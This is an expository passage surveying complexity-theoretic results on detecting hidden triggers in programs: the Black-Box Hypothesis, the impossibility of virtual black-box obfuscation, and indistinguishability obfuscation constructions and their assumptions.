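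No publicly known method finds an input with a given SHA-256 hash much faster than guessing. Bitcoin provides some evidence that this is hard. Its miners are paid to find inputs whose double SHA-256 output falls below a target, which is a looser requirement than matching one exact value, and they still make more than 10^23 guesses for each block on specialized chips. A solver that needed far fewer guesses would be worth a lot of money to them. This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has proved that SHA-256 is hard to invert. The hash check is also visible in the code, and a reviewer may well ask why that part of a payment program needs a hash function.

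### Whether reading beats running

Reading the code reveals k in the plain comparison but seems to bring the reviewer no closer to k in the hashed one, so the two examples give opposite impressions of how much source access helps.

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues distinguish two interpretations of Rice's theorem in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017). One is that all anyone can do with a program is run it. The other is that the halting problem is the easiest non-trivial question about a program's behavior, since solving any other such question would also solve the halting problem. Either interpretation could have a counterpart for circuits, with satisfiability in place of the halting problem.

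The obvious counterpart is false, because efficient algorithms can decide some non-trivial semantic properties of circuits. As Barak and colleagues recount, Borchert and Stephan pointed to one such property, "C(0) = 0", which holds when the circuit outputs 0 on the all-zeros input. Anyone can decide it by running the circuit once. For unbounded programs, the same question is undecidable, since the run might never end.

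Borchert and Stephan responded by considering only properties that depend on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. They proved that every non-trivial property of this kind is hard for UP, the class of NP problems in which each "yes" answer has exactly one proof. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* (Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2000) strengthened the result, and later work proved a form of NP-hardness.

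Barak and colleagues instead counted a property as trivial if a reviewer can decide it equally well with only query access. "C(0) = 0" is trivial in this sense, because the reviewer can query the circuit on input 0. Their conjecture, the "scaled-down Rice's theorem", is that every efficiently decidable semantic property of circuits is trivial. More exactly, if some randomized polynomial-time reviewer with source access can decide the property with an error probability of at most one third on every circuit, then so can some randomized polynomial-time reviewer who has only query access and knows the number of input bits and the size of the circuit. Researchers now call this the Black-Box Hypothesis.

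### Why nobody has settled it

If the Black-Box Hypothesis is true, then P ≠ NP, so proving it would also settle P versus NP, which is still an open problem. "This circuit outputs 1 on some input" is a semantic property, and by the guessing argument for the payment program, a reviewer with only query access can't decide it efficiently. The hypothesis then implies that a reviewer with the source code can't decide it efficiently either. This is stronger than P ≠ NP because it also rules out efficient randomized algorithms.

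Refuting it looks difficult too. An efficient algorithm for satisfiability would refute it, because satisfiability itself would be a counterexample. A somewhat slower algorithm would also be enough. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) considers the property that a circuit with n input bits accepts some input whose first k bits are all 0, which leaves n − k bits free. Suppose an algorithm could decide this property in time subexponential in the number of free bits and polynomial in the number of gates. For a suitable k, it would run in polynomial time, but deciding the property by querying the circuit would still take more than polynomially many queries. The recent 3-SAT algorithms do not obviously run fast enough, again because translating the circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for each gate.

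Another way to refute the hypothesis would be to find some other property that readers can decide and testers cannot. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Barak and colleagues refuted a version this way in which the reviewer must be right only about a promised set of circuits. Their argument does not carry over to reviewers who must be right about all circuits.

Reading the code helps when a program has a simple enough form. Impagliazzo and colleagues give the example of read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts that test one input bit at a time and never test the same bit twice on any path. Every path from the start to an "accept" box therefore corresponds to a real input. A reviewer can quickly search the flowchart for such a path to find out whether the program ever accepts, whereas a tester might need exponentially many queries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained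 Complexity via Quantum Natural Proofs*, note the same effect for formulas that are an OR of several ANDs. A reader can check the ANDs one by one, and the formula accepts some input unless every AND contradicts itself.

For some even simpler programs, reading the code adds nothing, because a tester can learn the whole program from queries. Monotone read-once formulas, for example, contain only AND and OR gates and use each input bit once. A tester can reconstruct such a formula with a number of queries proportional to n^2.

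Neither kind of example is evidence about general circuits, where a reviewer has to handle whatever code the author writes. The evidence from search problems is mixed. *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems* studies problems that always have a solution and proves that those that are hard with query access alone are not always hard with source access. Finding a trigger differs from these problems because a program without hidden behavior has no trigger.

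### Properties that only count

Impagliazzo and colleagues made the most progress on symmetric properties, the class Borchert and Stephan studied. These properties depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. "Has a trigger" is a symmetric property of the miter because it means the miter outputs 1 on at least one input. "Outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs" and "outputs 1 on more than half of all inputs" are also symmetric properties.

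They prove that if an efficient reviewer could decide even one non-trivial symmetric property from the source, satisfiability would have polynomial-size circuits. Each problem size would then have a reasonably small circuit that solves it, although there might be no efficient way to find that circuit.

The argument is easiest to see for the property "accepts an odd number of inputs". Suppose a reviewer can decide whether any circuit has this property, and we want to know whether a circuit C is satisfiable. If C accepts at most one input, it has the property exactly when it is satisfiable, so the reviewer's answer is the one we want. If C may accept many inputs, a method due to Valiant and Vazirani adds random conditions to C to produce a list of n new circuits. If C is unsatisfiable, so are all the new circuits. If C is satisfiable, then with probability at least one half, some circuit on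 the list accepts exactly one input. The reviewer checks each circuit on the list for the property.

For other symmetric properties, we need a circuit whose verdict changes when we change its output on any one of many inputs. If the property is non-trivial, there is a number k such that the verdict changes between circuits that accept k − 1 inputs and circuits that accept k. A small circuit can accept exactly k inputs by treating its input as a number and accepting if it is less than k. When k is at least half of 2^n, changing any one of those acceptances to a rejection changes the verdict. When k is smaller, we start with a circuit that accepts k − 1 inputs, and changing any one rejection to an acceptance changes the verdict. In both cases, at least half of all inputs are sensitive.

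We now take a circuit from the Valiant–Vazirani list, shift its inputs by a random amount, and XOR it with the circuit on the brink. If C is unsatisfiable, the verdict stays the same. If C is satisfiable, with probability at least one half the list contains a circuit that flips a single output, and with probability at least one half that output is sensitive. The verdict therefore changes with probability at least one quarter, and repeating the test makes the chance of missing a satisfiable C as small as we like. Because k differs for each input length and we may have no efficient way to compute it, the theorem gives circuits, which can have k built in, rather than an algorithm.

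Chapman and Williams model reviewers as polynomial-size circuits and restate the result as an equivalence. For symmetric properties, source access adds nothing to query access exactly when satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits. If satisfiability is that hard, source access adds nothing because no efficient reviewer can decide any non-trivial symmetric property, with or without the source.

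Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for all properties, so that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false only if satisfiability is fairly easy. They prove part of this. If an efficient reader can decide a property, and some function with a fairly small circuit is sensitive to the property at exponentially many inputs, then circuits of subexponential size can solve satisfiability. In 2017 that was good evidence that a refutation would be hard to find, because such a refutation would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The evidence is probably weaker now that the ordinary version of that hypothesis appears to be false. But the theorem's conclusion covers circuits with far more gates than inputs, and the new 3-SAT algorithms seem to help least with those.

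### Proofs for weak reviewers

Chapman and Williams prove versions of the hypothesis outright by weakening the reviewer. One of their reviewers belongs to AC0, the class of polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers and AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. AC0 circuits can't compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), which is one of the few strong limits on computation that anyone has proved without assumptions.

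The proof uses a trick that they call input-switching:

1. Suppose an AC0 reviewer can decide some non-trivial semantic property of circuits with a given number of inputs. Suppose also that the circuit that always outputs 0 lacks the property (the other case is similar), and let B be a circuit that has it.
2. For any string y, write a circuit D_y that outputs B(x) AND Parity(y) on input x. The string y is part of the program, as a list of constants.
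3. If y has an odd number of 1s, D_y computes the same function as B and so has the property. Otherwise D_y always outputs 0 and lacks it.
4. The text of D_y is the same for every y of a given length, apart from the constants, and each bit of the text depends on at most one bit of y. So producing the text requires practically no computation.
5. Giving that text to the reviewer reveals the parity of y. The combined procedure is still in AC0, which is impossible, so no such reviewer exists.

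The construction resembles the program "simulate M on w, then run B" in the proof of Rice's theorem, but uses parity in place of the halting problem. It works even for constant-depth reviewers whose size is somewhat more than polynomial. Chapman and Williams use a similar construction to show that reviewers with d − 1 layers can't decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs with d layers.

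These theorems seem to be weak evidence for the original hypothesis. An AC0 reviewer fails because it can't work out from the source what the code does on even one input. For example, it can't decide whether C(0) = 0, although a single query answers that. An ordinary reviewer given D_y would quickly compute the parity of y and cross out half the program. The proof needs a function that the program can compute and the reviewer cannot, so it doesn't apply to polynomial-time reviewers, who can evaluate any circuit they can read.

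Chapman and Williams get around this by making the program under review a nondeterministic circuit, which has extra guess bits and accepts an input if any setting of those bits makes it output 1. Real software can't do this. Running such a circuit on even one input is as hard as satisfiability. For these circuits, under mild conditions, the hypothesis is true exactly when the reviewer cannot solve satisfiability. It is not known whether the same is true for ordinary circuits.

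### Later work

Buhrman, Patro and Speelman conjectured that, for many properties, a quantum computer with the source code needs about as much time as the number of queries it would need without it. For satisfiability that number is about 2^(n/2), by Grover's search algorithm. For parity of the whole output table it is about 2^n, so a quantum computer would have almost no advantage over a classical one. The conjecture covers only properties that stay hard for a tester who knows that the program is small. Chen and colleagues show that parity and majority meet this condition for general circuits, provided that certain pseudorandom functions are secure against quantum computers. Their result makes the conjecture apply to more properties, but it does not test the conjecture's assumption that reading the code doesn't help.

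A second line of work has produced a version of Rice's theorem that does hold for circuits. Geniet, Goubault-Larrecq and Perrot (2026), in *Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions*, study circuits that describe graphs. Each circuit takes the numbers of two vertices as input and outputs 1 if an arrow leads from the first to the second. A small circuit can describe an enormous graph this way, such as the graph of all a machine's states and the steps between them. A reviewer might want to know whether the machine has a state it can never leave.

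An earlier theorem covers every question about graphs expressible in a logic whose formulas refer to vertices, sets of vertices and arrows. If infinitely many graphs of a suitably simple structure satisfy a formula and infinitely many do not, the corresponding question is NP-hard or coNP-hard. Borchert and Stephan's counterexample doesn't apply because the logic cannot single out vertex number 0. Geniet and colleagues extend the theorem to graphs with several kinds of arrow and to graphs that the reviewer already knows satisfy some condition.

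Such prior knowledge can make the problem easy. If the reviewer knows that either all possible arrows are present or none are, evaluating the circuit on one pair of vertices settles which. Geniet and colleagues prove hardness for conditions that still hold when two separate graphs satisfying them are placed side by side, and this condition can fail when that is done. They also show that the requirement of simple structure is hard to relax. There is a formula that is true of infinitely many planar graphs with at most four connections per vertex and false of infinitely many other such graphs, but the corresponding question can't be NP-hard or coNP-hard unless satisfiability is easy for a large set of input sizes.

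## Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

An author who wants to hide a trigger needs a compiler that makes reading a program no more useful than running it. In 2001, Barak and colleagues defined exactly what such a compiler would have to do, and proved that none can do it for every program. (The journal version followed in 2012.)

### The virtual black-box definition

An obfuscator O, which may be randomized, turns a circuit C into a new circuit O(C). The new circuit must compute the same function as C and be at most polynomially larger. Without the size limit, a complete table of outputs would count as a perfect obfuscation, because everything in it could be learned by querying the circuit.

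The remaining condition is the virtual black-box (VBB) property. For every efficient algorithm A, there must be an efficient algorithm S such that, for every circuit C, the following difference is negligible in the size of C:

```
| Pr[ A(O(C)) = 1 ]  −  Pr[ S^C(1^|C|) = 1 ] |
```

A is a reader who examines the obfuscated code and gives a one-bit verdict. S is a tester, which cryptographers call the simulator. The superscript C means that S can submit inputs to C and see the outputs, and 1^|C| is a string of |C| ones that gives S the circuit's size. If a reader can reach some verdict from the obfuscated code, a tester must be able to reach it with almost the same probability.

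Barak and colleagues limited the reader to one bit of output because proving that even a weaker requirement can't be met is a stronger result. If A could output anything, the definition would fail trivially, because A could output O(C) itself. O(C) is a working program for C, and a tester can't produce one for a function that is hard to learn from queries.

A VBB obfuscator would be ideal for the payment program's author. A tester has almost no chance of telling the honest program from the one with a random trigger. If the author pads the two programs to the same size and obfuscates whichever one they submit, the VBB definition implies that someone reading the code has almost no chance either.

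### Two programs that give each other away

The proof uses two secret random strings, α and β, each n bits long, and two programs that contain them:

```
C_{α,β}(x):  if x = α, output β; otherwise output n zeros
D_{α,β}(P):  if program P outputs β on input α, output 1; otherwise output 0
```

C_{α,β} works like a password check that outputs a second password, β, when given the correct password, α. D_{α,β} takes the code of a program P as input and tests whether P outputs β when given α. It stops the test after a fixed number of steps, because P might run forever. Let Z be a program that always outputs n zeros.

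A reader who holds obfuscated versions of C_{α,β} and D_{α,β} can run the second on the code of the first. The result is always 1, however thorough the obfuscation, because both programs still compute their original functions. With Z in place of C_{α,β}, the result is 0 unless β is all zeros, which has probability 2^-n.

A tester can query both programs but will almost never notice if Z replaces C_{α,β}. C_{α,β} and Z differ only on input α, and each query has a 2^-n chance of being α. The tester could also write programs and submit them to D_{α,β}, but each one has only a 2^-n chance of mapping α to β.

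So replacing C_{α,β} with Z lowers the reader's probability of answering 1 from 1 to almost 0, but changes any tester's probability by only a negligible amount. No tester can match the reader in both cases, which contradicts the VBB property for a pair of programs.

The tester fails because they don't have the program's code. The code is a short description of a function, and other programs can take that description as input. Queries give the tester only the function's values at the points they tried.

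### Joining the programs

The definition concerns a single program, so Barak and colleagues combine C_{α,β} and D_{α,β} into one. The combined program takes an extra input bit and behaves like C_{α,β} if the bit is 0 and like D_{α,β} if it is 1. The reader makes two copies of the obfuscated program, fixes the extra bit at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and runs the second copy on the text of the first. This completes the proof, without any unproved assumption, for programs that accept inputs of any length.

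Circuits need a different argument because each has a fixed number of input bits. Both copies come from the same obfuscated circuit, so each is about as large as the whole. A circuit that uses all its input bits has a description longer than its input, so the description of one copy doesn't fit into the input of the other. Widening the input of D_{α,β} doesn't solve this, because it also makes the joined circuit larger, and the obfuscator may enlarge it further.

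Barak and colleagues solve this by feeding the circuit in one gate at a time, using encrypted values. They replace D_{α,β} with a circuit that contains a secret encryption key as well as α and β. It accepts three kinds of request:

| The reader submits | The circuit returns |
|---|---|
| A position i | An encryption of the i-th bit of α |
| Two encrypted bits and an operation such as AND | An encryption of the result |
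| n encrypted bits | α, if the bits decrypt to β |

Each request is short, however large the circuit under examination. The reader's attack then runs as follows:

1. Request encryptions of all the bits of α.
2. Go through the gates of the copy that should behave like C_{α,β}, requesting the matching operation for each gate. A million gates take about a million requests.
3. After the last gate, the reader holds an encryption of that copy's output on α. If the copy does behave like C_{α,β}, this output is β.
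4. Submit those encrypted bits and receive α in readable form.
5. Run the copy on α. Any output other than zeros shows that the copy is C_{α,β} and not Z.

The attack identifies C_{α,β} with probability 1 − 2^-n and never misidentifies Z as C_{α,β}. A tester can make the same requests but cannot see the circuit's gates, so it can run C_{α,β} only on unencrypted inputs, and it has α only in encrypted form.

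To encrypt a bit b, the circuit picks a random string r and outputs r together with b XOR f(r), where f is a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Barak and colleagues prove that this encryption stays secure even if an attacker can request operations on encrypted bits. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, so the circuit version of the theorem assumes that one-way functions exist.

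For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, even this assumption is unnecessary. Suppose such an obfuscator existed, and someone used it on a program that outputs a secret bit b on a secret input α and 0 on every other input. A tester could not find b, so by the VBB property a reader could not find it either. The obfuscation process would then be a one-way function. So if efficient VBB obfuscators existed, one-way functions would exist too, and their existence implies that VBB obfuscators do not exist.

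### Programs that cannot keep their source secret

Barak and colleagues add one more component that, on input α, outputs the full text of the encryption circuit and another secret string, γ. Once the attack has found α, the reader can recover β, γ and the rest of the original source from any program that computes the same function. The string γ still looks random to a tester. Barak and colleagues call such a family of circuits unobfuscatable.

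The obfuscator fails even if it has unlimited time, has to work on only a small (but non-negligible) fraction of the family, and has to hide only one particular bit of γ from one particular attack.

Allowing the obfuscated program to make occasional mistakes doesn't help either, provided that its probability of error on each input, over the obfuscator's random choices, is at most some small ε. The proof needs another step here because the attack's requests depend on the gates of the obfuscated circuit, so a hostile obfuscator could place errors in exactly the answers the attack needs. Barak and colleagues therefore let the reader add a random string to each request, so that every answer is a fresh random encryption. A request then depends on the obfuscated gates only through two hidden bits and one of 16 operations, which gives 64 combinations, so the chance that any given answer is wrong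 is at most 64ε.

They leave open whether an obfuscator could succeed if its output only had to be right on most randomly chosen inputs. Under this much looser standard, a program that rejects everything would be a good approximation of one that checks digital signatures, because a signature checker rejects nearly every random string. An author with a trigger to hide could not rely on this standard, because the obfuscated program might get the trigger input wrong.

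Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs does little to avoid this impossibility. Unobfuscatable circuits exist even in TC0, which is AC0 with extra gates that test whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. This result assumes that Blum integers, which are certain products of two primes, are hard to factor. It leaves open only very weak classes such as AC0. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the impossibility to obfuscators that turn an ordinary circuit into a quantum state.

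Barak and colleagues also build the same weakness into useful tools, which answers the objection that nobody would write a program that helps strangers run other programs on its encrypted secrets. In their example, they add an unobfuscatable circuit to a secure digital signature scheme. Each signature on a message consists of the ordinary signature, the circuit's output on the message, and the signing key XORed with γ. The scheme remains secure against someone who sees only signatures, because they can't remove γ, but someone who holds any program that produces these signatures can recover γ and then the key.

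"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" also constructs encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions that cannot be obfuscated. This means no general method can turn every secret-key encryption scheme into a public-key one by obfuscating its encryption program, as some had hoped. These examples are also artificial, since somebody had to add the weakness deliberately.

### Readers with outside information

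Goldwasser and Kalai's *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005) extended the impossibility to more natural functions by giving the reader extra information. Suppose Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only messages beginning "subject:travel". A month later, she gives him another for messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, and Bob can use one to help him study the other. Goldwasser and Kalai argue that a useful definition of obfuscation must allow for such auxiliary input, and they give it to both the reader and the tester.

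The argument covers functions whose outputs on some list of inputs look too random for a tester to compress. These include pseudorandom functions, as well as secure encryption and randomized signatures if the program draws its random choices from a secret pseudorandom function. If the list is long enough, the obfuscated program is a circuit that gets every output right despite being much shorter than the list of outputs, and a tester can't produce such a circuit.

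Suppose the auxiliary input is a program that outputs a secret bit when given a small circuit that produces the right outputs on the list. The reader can submit the obfuscated program and get the bit, but the tester has no such circuit to submit. This auxiliary program serves much the same purpose as D_{α,β}, but it is separate from the obfuscated program, which can therefore be an ordinary encryption function.

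This argument has a gap because the auxiliary program must hide its own bit from the tester, and so needs an obfuscator too. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore prove only that at least one of two things is impossible when such auxiliary input is present: obfuscating programs like the auxiliary one, or obfuscating any function with these hard-to-compress outputs. They do prove outright that some programs that release an output only to users who supply the solution to a puzzle cannot be obfuscated, even if the auxiliary input is fixed before anyone chooses the program.

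Indistinguishability obfuscation is weaker than VBB obfuscation, and the 2001 proof does not rule it out. It requires only that obfuscations of two equal-sized circuits for the same function look alike. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) show that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, then VBB obfuscation with auxiliary input is impossible for every family of circuits with hard-to-compress outputs, including all pseudorandom functions.

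These results are less useful to a reviewer than they sound. The auxiliary input in the proofs is a program built to give useful information to anyone who has the code, and a reviewer of the payment program would not normally have such a program.

### A question readers can answer and testers cannot

The unobfuscatable circuits also show that reading can beat testing on a question about behavior. Suppose a reviewer knows that a circuit computes the same function as some member of the unobfuscatable family, and must decide whether the first bit of γ is 1. That bit depends only on the function, because every circuit for the function leads to the same γ. A reviewer who reads the circuit can always find the answer in polynomial time, while one who only tests it can do only negligibly better than guessing.

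If one-way functions exist, this refutes the promise version of the scaled-down Rice's theorem. An efficient randomized algorithm for satisfiability would refute it too, so the promise version could be true only if satisfiability is hard but one-way functions do not exist.

The recovery attack does not refute the Black-Box Hypothesis itself, because the hypothesis includes no promise about which circuits the reader is given. A reader could still run the attack on an arbitrary circuit and get a candidate for its original source. But the circuit might differ from that candidate on a single input, and ruling this out is the general problem of finding a trigger.

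Barak and colleagues also looked for a hint in computability theory, where running time doesn't matter. A tester who knows the length of a program can decide anything about its behavior that a reader can, even with a promise. The tester lists every program of that length and discards those that disagree with the test results so far. At each stage, they apply the reader's method to the remaining programs, and they stop when it gives the same answer for all of them. This takes an extremely long time but always finishes, so the reader's only advantage over this tester on questions about behavior is speed. A counterexample shows that the result can fail if the tester doesn't know the program's length.

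### Is obfuscation impossible?

People often shorten the theorem to "obfuscation is impossible", but *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) says more carefully that VBB obfuscation is impossible "in general". A contributor to the technology news site Slashdot presented the work of Barak and colleagues as a mathematical proof that software alone can't enforce copy protection on a PC. The theorem shows that some programs can't be perfectly obfuscated by any tool, but a film player need not be one of them. Even a perfectly obfuscated player has to output the film, which the viewer could record, but that is a separate problem. The theorem does refute any vendor's claim to have a tool that hides everything about every program.

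The theorem does not show that careful reading will eventually expose every secret, or that any particular hidden trigger can be found, and it provides no method for finding planted behavior. The recovery attack works only because its target program contains a component that operates on the program's encrypted secrets. The payment program has no such component, so the attack would not work on it.

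Cryptographers can obfuscate the other half of the counterexample. C_{α,β} and the payment program's comparison with its trigger are both point functions, programs that respond to a single secret input. Goldwasser and Kalai credit Canetti and Wee with obfuscators for point functions that output a single bit, under various assumptions about which problems are hard. These obfuscators satisfy a slightly weaker form of the VBB property, in which the tester may do worse than the reader by any small margin fixed in advance. Goldwasser and Kalai describe auxiliary input that would probably break Wee's version, but they prove that point-function obfuscators remain secure if the auxiliary input does not depend on the secret.

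Researchers have since also found obfuscators for compute-and-compare functions, which apply a function to the input and compare the result with a secret value. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (2026) still uses a VBB guarantee to define obfuscation for point functions. A programmer who wants to hide a trigger can therefore use a program like C_{α,β} and leave out D_{α,β}.

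## Indistinguishability obfuscation: what it promises, rests on and costs

Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) alongside their impossibility proof. Cryptographers took almost twenty years to construct a polynomial-time obfuscator that satisfies the definition under well-studied assumptions, and its computational overhead is still far too high for ordinary software.

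### The definition

An indistinguishability obfuscator is a randomized polynomial-time algorithm. Its output iO(C) must compute the same function as the circuit C. In addition, if two circuits C0 and C1 have the same size and agree on every input, the following difference must be negligible for every efficient reader A:

```
| Pr[ A(iO(C0)) = 1 ]  −  Pr[ A(iO(C1)) = 1 ] |
```

The obfuscator also takes a security parameter, a number that sets how much work an attack should need, so that the guarantee can cover small circuits too.

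Suppose a payment needs the approval of at least two of three managers, a, b and c. Two programmers write the rule differently:

```
C0:  (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))
C1:  (a OR b) AND (c OR (a AND b))
```

Circuits C0 and C1 both have four gates and output 1 exactly when at least two inputs are 1. Anyone can tell them apart as written, because C0 ends in an OR and C1 in an AND. If someone obfuscates one of them, an efficient reader can only guess which one it was. The reader can still learn the whole function by running the obfuscated circuit on all eight inputs.

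The definition doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every program for a function reveals some secret, as with Barak and colleagues' unobfuscatable circuits, the program iO produces reveals it too. The definition also applies only to circuits that agree on every input, so it doesn't directly cover the honest payment program and the version with a trigger.

### An obfuscator that takes too long

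iO is easy to achieve without the time limit. The obfuscator lists all circuits of the same size as C in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. C0 and C1 lead to the same circuit, so even a reader with unlimited time can't tell which one the obfuscator started from.

This is quick for four gates and three inputs. For the payment program, comparing one candidate with the original on every input takes at least 2^128 runs, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of gates. The open question was therefore whether a polynomial-time obfuscator exists.

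If P = NP, efficient iO exists, because checking equivalence is then easy and a bit-by-bit search can efficiently find the first equivalent circuit in lexicographic order. A proof that efficient iO is impossible would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. For the same reason, iO alone does not guarantee that any problem is hard, so most of its uses in cryptography also require one-way functions.

### Why iO is the best possible obfuscation

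In 2007, Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that efficient iO hides everything about a program that any obfuscator with output of comparable size could hide. Let B be a rival obfuscator. The proof is short:

1. Pad C with useless gates until it is as large as B(C). The two circuits now have the same size and compute the same function, so their iO obfuscations are indistinguishable.
2. Suppose an efficient reader can work out some yes-or-no fact about C from the obfuscation of the padded circuit. The same method must work almost as well on iO(B(C)), or it would tell the two obfuscations apart.
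3. Anyone who holds B(C) can run iO on it and then apply the reader's method. So B(C) did not hide the fact either.

Conversely, if an efficient obfuscator is best possible in this sense, a reader could have produced from C1 whatever they see in the obfuscation of C0, so the obfuscations of C0 and C1 must look alike.

The last step of the proof works only if iO is fast enough for the holder of B(C) to run it. The alphabetical obfuscator is too slow, and it can reveal more than a fast one would. It turns all programs of a given size that match the specification into the same circuit, and any program of that size with a trigger into a different circuit. Comparing its outputs would therefore show whether a program has a trigger, which is hard for a reviewer to determine.

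"Best possible" only compares iO with other obfuscators. For point functions, this comparison gives a concrete guarantee because cryptographers have special-purpose obfuscators for them, and iO applied to a sufficiently padded point function hides at least as much as those obfuscators do. For most programs, nobody knows how much the best obfuscator can hide.

### From the first candidate to three assumptions

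Garg and five colleagues published the first candidate indistinguishability obfuscator for all circuits in 2013. It turns a circuit into a long product of matrices and encodes the entries with a multilinear map. The map lets anyone add and multiply the encoded numbers and test whether the final result is zero, which gives the program's output. It is supposed to reveal nothing else.

The encodings contain random noise, and each test that came out as zero also leaked an equation about that noise. In what cryptographers call a zeroizing attack, an attacker with enough of these equations could recover information that the encoding should have hidden. In 2016, Miles, Sahai and Zhandry presented two simple equivalent programs and an efficient way to tell their obfuscations apart under several early candidates, which violates the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation.

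From 2016, Lin worked on reducing how many encoded numbers the map has to multiply together. She got the number down to 30 and later to 3. At 2, the tool is a bilinear map, which cryptographers already use on elliptic curves. Jain, Lin and Sahai reached that point in 2020, in a construction published the next year. It uses four assumptions:

| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman | In certain elliptic-curve groups with a bilinear map, someone given g^a and g^b can't tell g^(ab) from a random element |
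| Learning with errors (LWE) | Linear equations in secret numbers look random if each contains a small error |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields | Such equations also look random if most are exact and a few are completely wrong |
| Local pseudorandom generators | A generator can be secure even if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits and the output is much longer than the seed |

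In 2022, the same three researchers removed the need for LWE and replaced the Diffie–Hellman assumption with a related one, the decisional linear assumption, under which group elements that hide two numbers do not help anyone recognize an element that hides their sum. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, list the current minimum as the decisional linear assumption, LPN over large fields, and either local generators or sparse LPN, in which each equation involves only a few of the secret numbers.

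These constructions first build functional encryption, in which a key made for a function f turns an encryption of x into f(x) and reveals nothing else about x. The obfuscated program is a series of keys and one ciphertext, which contains the circuit C and an empty input. The first key turns the ciphertext into two new ones, one for inputs starting with 0 and one for inputs starting with 1. The user keeps the one that matches their input and applies the next key. After the last input bit, a final key outputs C(x). Each step must run the encryption algorithm inside a decryption, which is a large part of why iO is so slow.

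### Quantum computers and the search for a replacement

A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to compute a from g^a, which would break the assumptions about bilinear maps. In code review, the attacker is the reviewer, so a reviewer with such a computer might defeat the obfuscation.

Most cryptographers expect LWE to withstand quantum computers, but nobody has built iO from LWE alone. Many attempts start from an easier task, in which the obfuscator may run for as long as it would take to write out the program's whole truth table, but its output must be noticeably smaller than the table. A solution to this task, combined with LWE, is enough to build full iO.

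*Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) describes the usual template. The obfuscator encrypts the circuit with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets anyone compute on encrypted data. The user can then compute an encrypted truth table, and the obfuscator supplies a short hint for decrypting it. If the obfuscator publishes the simplest hint undisguised, an attacker can solve for the secret key. Designers therefore disguise the hint and assume that LWE remains secure against an attacker who has seen the disguised version.

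Attackers have repeatedly found problems with such assumptions. Hsieh and colleagues catalogue them by what the attackers exploited:

| Assumption | What attackers exploited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness security | The hint | Counterexample, 2021 |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | Noise that leaks when the user applies the hint | Counterexample, 2021 |
| Subspace flooding | The hint | Attack, 2023 |
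| Private-coin evasive LWE | Leaked noise | Counterexample, 2025 |

Unlike an attack, which breaks the assumption itself, a counterexample breaks only one way of filling in the assumption's details, and a designer may be able to avoid that way. The last assumption in the table supports a weaker kind of obfuscation, for functions whose outputs look random.

Two groups proposed replacements at the CRYPTO conference in August 2025. Hsieh and colleagues use hints that look random on their own and satisfy an exact equation, so that applying them in the obvious way leaks no noise. Cini and colleagues make it possible for many different hints to decrypt the table, then publish one at random. They prove part of the security from NTRU, an established lattice assumption, but also need a new assumption, Equivocal LWE. Both groups tested their new assumptions against known attacks, which is weaker evidence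 than years of failed attacks by other researchers.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) showed in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that, assuming a strong form of LWE, being able to obfuscate pseudorandom functions in a suitable sense is enough to obfuscate every circuit. In December 2025, Branco and colleagues still wrote that all lattice-based candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which have been broken.

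### Programs with a proof that they are equivalent

The security proofs of the general constructions go through the inputs one by one. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* (2022), explain why this may be hard to avoid. A security proof normally shows how to turn any successful attacker into an algorithm for a problem believed to be hard. Imagine a fake attacker who picks two programs that differ only on one input, x*, and tells their obfuscations apart by running both on x*. This attacker has broken nothing, because the programs are not equivalent. If the security proof accepted the attacker anyway, it would yield an efficient algorithm for the hard problem. So the proof seems to need a way to check equivalence, and the only general method is to try every input. (Jain and Jin stress that this is an informal argument.)

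The input x* is effectively a trigger, so a cryptographer proving an obfuscator secure faces the same difficulty as a code reviewer. For n input bits, the security guarantee weakens by a factor of about 2^n. Designers must compensate with stronger assumptions and larger parameters, and they must fix the input length in advance.

Jain and Jin avoid the exhaustive check when the two circuits have a short proof of equivalence. Because each line of a logical proof depends on only a few earlier lines, they can turn the proof into a series of circuits leading from one to the other, in which neighboring circuits differ in only about log n gates. Checking such a small change by trying every case takes polynomial time. Their obfuscator works gate by gate, so the security proof can replace one small piece at a time. The loss of security then depends on the size of the piece, not the length of the input.

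The method also covers Turing machines that accept inputs of any length, provided the machines can be proved equivalent in PV. Cook introduced this logical theory in 1975 to capture reasoning that uses only polynomial-time concepts. A single PV proof covers all input lengths and yields a short proof for each. Jain, Jin and colleagues point out in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that the size of the obfuscated program then no longer has to grow with the longest allowed input.

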